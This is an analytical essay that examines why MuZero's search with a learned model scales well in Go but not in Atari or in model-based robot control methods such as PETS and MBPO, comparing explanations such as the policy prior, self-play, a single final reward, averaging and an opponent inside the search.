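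Schrittwieser and colleagues favour a general form of this explanation, that search scales better in Go "presumably" because the model is less accurate in Atari, but they did not test it. The best evidence for it comes from Guei and colleagues. Their decoded boards stayed accurate over more predicted steps than their decoded Atari screens, and they attribute the difference to how visually complex the observations are. They also found the representation network less accurate in Gomoku than in Go, probably because their Gomoku board was larger (15 by 15 instead of 9 by 9). If so, their results for small-board Go may be too optimistic for the full 19-by-19 board, although the original MuZero used much larger networks.

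If this explanation is right, long searches should hurt MuZero's play when the outcome of a move is uncertain. This happened in chess when Ozair and colleagues hid the opponent's replies from MuZero.

Determinism cannot be the whole explanation, because the Atari emulator and the simulated robots in PETS and MBPO are deterministic too. Unlike board games, though, the robots have continuous states, and the Atari screen doesn't show everything that matters, such as when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman will become dangerous again.

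A network may not learn a game's rules exactly, even if it could. MuZero doesn't round its hidden state to a legal board, so errors can build up in Go as they do for a robot, and Guei and colleagues saw some stones blur after 20 steps. Cart Pole also has simple deterministic rules, but He and colleagues found that MuZero's errors there grew steadily with the horizon.

### A prior that keeps the search on familiar moves

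He et al. and Hamrick et al. both argue that the policy prior steers the search towards moves that the networks can evaluate. The effect compounds with depth. Four moves in a row with priors of 0.8 have a combined prior of 0.41, while four moves with priors of 0.1 have a combined prior of 0.0001. In a two-player game, the prior proposes moves for both sides, so the search mostly visits positions like those in MuZero's own training games.

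The "free search" experiment by He and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the prior does more than save time. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true dynamics. With the true dynamics, longer searches quickly made up for the missing prior, but with the learned model they did not. This is what we would expect if the prior also keeps the search away from the model's errors.

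But MuZero has a prior in Atari too, and the prior's influence fades as the search grows. The prior should therefore protect short searches best, so it doesn't easily explain why a search a hundred times as long as in training did no harm in Go.

The number of possible moves may help explain why MuZero's search holds up better in board games. Suppose a Go position is evenly balanced, so that the favoured move has a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With MuZero's constants, a search of 80,000 simulations, or about ten seconds, never tries a move at the root whose prior is below about 0.0006. Assuming the trained prior is concentrated enough to put 98% of its probability on 60 moves, the other 300 have an average prior of about 0.00007, so even the ten-second search would ignore most of the board. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the prior has far fewer bad moves to exclude.

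PETS has no prior over actions, and its planner, CEM, starts from a broad distribution. MBPO has a policy that chooses the actions in its rollouts, but it optimizes this policy against the model, and nothing in the method keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data.

### Self-play as a source of data

MuZero learns board games by playing against itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the self-play program gets a new copy of the network every 1,000 training steps, and that training draws on the most recent million games. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for self-play and 16 for training.

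If the search starts to overrate a line of play, MuZero soon plays that line in real games, and the results become training data. This is data aggregation on a very large scale. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the million stored games contain 200 million positions, more than 600 times the 300,000 real steps that MBPO needed on Ant.

Only the board games have an opponent. Fresh data alone does not distinguish Go from Atari, because MuZero generates its own Atari data in the same way and trained on 20 billion frames. PETS and MBPO also collect new data as they learn, although they try to use as little as possible.

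Suppose Black's search overrates an invasion of White's territory, and Black plays it. White searches from the real board for the strongest reply. If White finds it and wins, every position in that game, including those just after the invasion, gets a value target of −1 for Black. In Ms. Pacman, by contrast, the ghosts don't search for weaknesses in the player's plan, so a bad plan may succeed by luck many times.

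Self-play has a weakness because both players use the same networks. If the value network misjudges some type of position, White may not look for the winning reply, and the games then seem to confirm Black's mistake. Amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into such positions. Those programs search with the true rules, so the flaw lies in the value network and not in the dynamics.

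There is also some evidence that self-play isn't necessary. Ozair and colleagues trained chess agents on recorded human games, and the agent that got worse with longer searches was the one that could not see the opponent's moves. A direct test would be to train MuZero on a fixed set of Go games and then lengthen its search. If self-play matters, that agent should get worse sooner than one that learned from its own games.

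### A single result at the end

In Go, chess and shogi, the only reward is the final result, and MuZero does not train its reward prediction. In Atari, the dynamics network predicts a reward after every action, and the search adds up these predicted rewards.

A false reward distorts the search more than a value error of the same size. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.5 for the first move of a line when the true reward is zero. Every simulation through this move includes that reward, so after 100 visits the move's average is 0.5 too high. If the model instead overrates one position further down the line by 0.5, the error enters only the simulation that first reaches that position, so after 100 visits it raises the average by 0.005.

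*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) proves how much a single misleading reward near the root can slow a search. Its example is a tree with two moves at every position and a prior that gives both moves equal probability. One of the first two moves earns a reward of α, between 0 and 1, while the goal is somewhere below the other. An AlphaZero-style search keeps returning to the reward. If α is 0.5 and the goal is eleven moves deep, breadth-first search finds it after at most about 4,100 positions, but the AlphaZero-style search needs at least 262,000 steps. The reward in this example is real, but one that a learned model predicted wrongly would have the same effect.

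MuZero's rescaling of Atari values also lets one false prediction shrink the differences between moves. Suppose three moves have values of 10, 11 and 12, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1. If the search then finds a false value of 50 anywhere in the tree, the three values become 0, 0.025 and 0.05. These differences are so small that the search chooses among the three moves mostly by their priors and visit counts. In Go the scale is fixed, and no prediction can exceed the value of a certain win.

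These arguments come from the search formulas, and there is little experimental evidence for them. When Hamrick and colleagues lengthened the search, only Acrobot and Sokoban improved, both slightly. Their version of Acrobot has sparse rewards, which fits the explanation, but two small gains are weak evidence.

There is also strong evidence that a single final score does not prevent exploitation. The planners in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* score only the end of each plan, yet CEM ended up failing 52% of the Wall problems it had solved at some point. A Go program can also make the largest error the scale allows by predicting a certain win in a lost position.

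In the running tasks of the PETS and MBPO experiments, the robot earns a reward at every step, so the planner has many chances to find an overestimated reward.

### Averaging over many positions

Chess programs traditionally use alpha-beta search, which computes a minimax value. It assumes each player chooses their best move and passes the value of the resulting position up the tree unchanged. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that this is risky with neural networks. Minimax passes the largest errors up to the root, whereas errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions. The paper suggests that averaging may be why AlphaZero can combine a neural network with a deep search.

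Guei and colleagues' measurements support this for Go, where averaging greatly reduced the error, but not for Pong, where the errors were all in the same direction. Older support comes from a family of artificial games called P-games. In *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (2013), two programs searched to the same depth with the same evaluation function, and the one that averaged clearly beat the one that used minimax. The paper warns that results from a single game are weak evidence about a method.

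However, averaging is not essential for strong play. According to *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (2026), Athénan, a program that learns with a form of minimax search, plays better than AlphaZero at practical training times and is at least thirty times faster. Athénan's own designer and a colleague made the comparison. It concerns only errors in learned values, because both programs know the rules.

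Averaging should protect against model errors least in long searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this type of tree search converges to the minimax value in two-player games. If one reply receives 90% of the visits, the average is already close to that reply's value, even if that value is wrong.

MuZero averages value estimates in Atari as well. PETS averages predicted returns over 20 particles for each plan, but CEM then keeps the plans with the highest averages.

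### An opponent inside the search

A planner with no opponent chooses every action in its plan, so it can favour actions whose outcomes the model overestimates at every step. In a two-player search, the opponent chooses every other move, so an overrated line must still look good after the best reply the search can find. This explanation is a hypothesis, and no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect.

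Suppose every position has a true value of 0, and the predicted values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A planner with no opponent chooses one of five actions and then one of five more, so it compares 25 plans. The best-looking plan has a predicted value of about 2.0 on average. Now suppose Black chooses one of five moves and White answers with one of five replies. White picks the reply with the lowest predicted value for Black, which is −1.2 on average. Black picks the move with the highest predicted value after White's reply. That value averages about −0.4, so the search slightly underestimates the position instead of overestimating it.

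Rare flaws also have less effect, for the same reason as in an ensemble. For a bad move to look good, every reply has to be wrongly evaluated as lost for White, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. As in an ensemble, shared errors are still a problem: if the value network overrates a whole type of position and all five replies lead to such a position, none of them will expose the mistake. Even when one reply would expose it, the prior may keep the search from trying that reply.

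The opponent's choices don't remove the model's errors, and they can make a good move look bad, because the search also finds replies that the model wrongly rates as strong. Guei and colleagues found that in Go and Gomoku the model predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's, so the search may check one player's moves less reliably than the other's.

The chess experiment by Ozair and colleagues comes closest to testing how much the opponent's moves matter in the search. With those moves hidden, plain MuZero played badly, while an agent whose search could choose replies that were bad for the player did well. But hiding the moves also removed information the model needed, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the lack of an opponent in the search.

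Neither Atari games nor the robot tasks of PETS and MBPO have an opponent whose moves the search can choose. Pong has an opponent, but the model treats it as part of the environment.

### A new search from the real board

After each move, MuZero receives the real board, including the opponent's actual reply, and starts a new search from there. It discards the hidden states it had predicted, so errors in them don't carry over to the next decision.

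Searching again from the real position at every move limits the damage from model errors, but it probably doesn't explain why MuZero's search holds up better in board games. MuZero also searches again from real observations in Atari, at every fourth frame, and PETS replans after every action. MBPO does not search when it acts, but its policy sees the real state at every step and its rollouts start from real states.

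Replanning also can't explain why MuZero does so well with a ten-second search, because it replans just as often when it searches for a tenth of a second. With replanning, CEM solved 85% of the TwoRoom problems in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, but it still failed often on Cube, where a bad plan can leave the cube in an awkward place. Go is more like Cube than TwoRoom, because a player can't take back a stone. If replanning were the main protection, Go should be one of the harder cases.

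### A value network that does most of the work

The dynamics network may not have to be very good. If the value network can evaluate a position almost as well as a deep search can, the dynamics network only has to track the position for a few moves without losing the information the value network uses.

Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model mainly helps MuZero represent values and policies. They cite Danihelka and colleagues, who later improved MuZero's search and reached strong performance in Go with as few as two or four simulations per move. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero in 9×9 Go with search trees only two moves deep, and its policy prior was still reasonably strong.

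Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the dynamics network also adds to the evaluation. AlphaZero evaluates every position with a network built from 20 residual blocks. MuZero's representation and dynamics networks have 16 each, and reaching a position ten moves deep in the search tree takes one pass through the first and ten through the second, a total of 176 blocks. MuZero may be reusing its analysis of earlier positions, which could explain why it slightly surpassed AlphaZero in Go with less computation per position. If so, the hidden state could support a good evaluation even if it no longer represents the board exactly.

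Another difference is that MuZero's value network learns from actual game results in board games, while its Atari target includes the search's value estimate from ten steps later, discounted to 97% (0.997¹⁰). Errors from searching with the learned model can therefore enter the training target in Atari, but not in Go. MBPO is even more exposed to model errors because its value function learns from simulated transitions. PETS has no value function, so its model must predict every reward up to the end of the plan.

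Go was one of only two tasks in which Hamrick and colleagues found that search during play made a large difference, which suggests that MuZero's strength there does not come almost entirely from its value network. They also tested whether the search needs to balance exploring new moves against following the best ones throughout the tree, or only at the first move. The choice made a difference only in Go. A strong value network probably makes the dynamics network's task easier, but the dynamics network still has to be accurate over many moves.

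### Which features separate Go from the rest

| Feature | Go | Atari | PETS and MBPO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete states, fully visible | Yes | No, some information is hidden | No, states are continuous |
| Policy prior in the search | Yes | Yes | Not in PETS; MBPO's policy chooses actions in rollouts |
| Fresh data from the agent's own play | Yes | Yes | Yes, but much less |
| Opponent who punishes mistakes in real play | Yes | No | No |
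| No reward before the end | Yes | No | No, in the running tasks |
| Averaged values | Yes | Yes | PETS averages over particles |
| Opponent's replies inside the search | Yes | No | No |
| New decision from each real state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value function trained on real final results | Yes | Only partly on real rewards | No |

MuZero also uses the prior, the averaging, the fresh data and the replanning in Atari, so none of them alone can explain why its search holds up better in board games. They may still be necessary. Without the prior, for example, the search might fail in Go too.

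The remaining features are discrete and visible states, an opponent, a single final reward, and values learned from real results. The evidence is strongest for discrete and visible states, because Guei and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy directly. The opponent's role in the search is the most interesting untested explanation, since it would remove the optimism that misleads planners such as CEM. But Go, chess and shogi have all of these features, so comparing them with Atari can't show which one matters.

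The contrast may also be weaker than it looks. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that in Atari the trained policy network has already absorbed the benefits of search. If so, long searches would add little there even with a perfect model. The comparison with PETS and MBPO is even looser, because those methods differ from MuZero in task, planner, type of model and amount of data.

### What a clean test would need

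Comparing MuZero with AlphaZero doesn't isolate the effect of MuZero's learned model. *MiniZero* (2023) compares the two on Go and Othello in a single software framework, which removes differences in implementation, but the agents are still trained separately, each with its own value network and training games. In the original Go test, the networks also had different sizes. If MuZero's model makes it choose worse moves, a better value network could hide the damage.

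A cleaner test would compare two versions of a single trained MuZero that differ only in their dynamics. One would search as usual. The other would use a program that implements the rules to work out the real board at every position in the tree, and MuZero's representation network would encode it. If the second version pulled ahead as the search grew, errors in the dynamics network would be the cause. Hamrick and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the real simulator on seven tasks, but not on Go, for which there seems to be no published equivalent. However, if MuZero does reuse its analysis of earlier positions, encoding every board afresh would remove that advantage and could make the version with the true rules play worse.

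The results would be most informative for very long searches, where MuZero's advantage may end. One reader of the original graph put AlphaZero ahead from about 20 seconds per move, which lightvector blamed on errors that build up in MuZero's hidden state. A second possible reason is that longer searches try moves with lower priors. At 400,000 simulations, the search would try moves at the root with priors down to about 0.0002, compared with 0.0006 at 80,000, so it would start to explore moves that MuZero's training games rarely or never contained. AlphaZero's search would reach such moves too, but it uses the real rules, so the resulting board positions would be correct.
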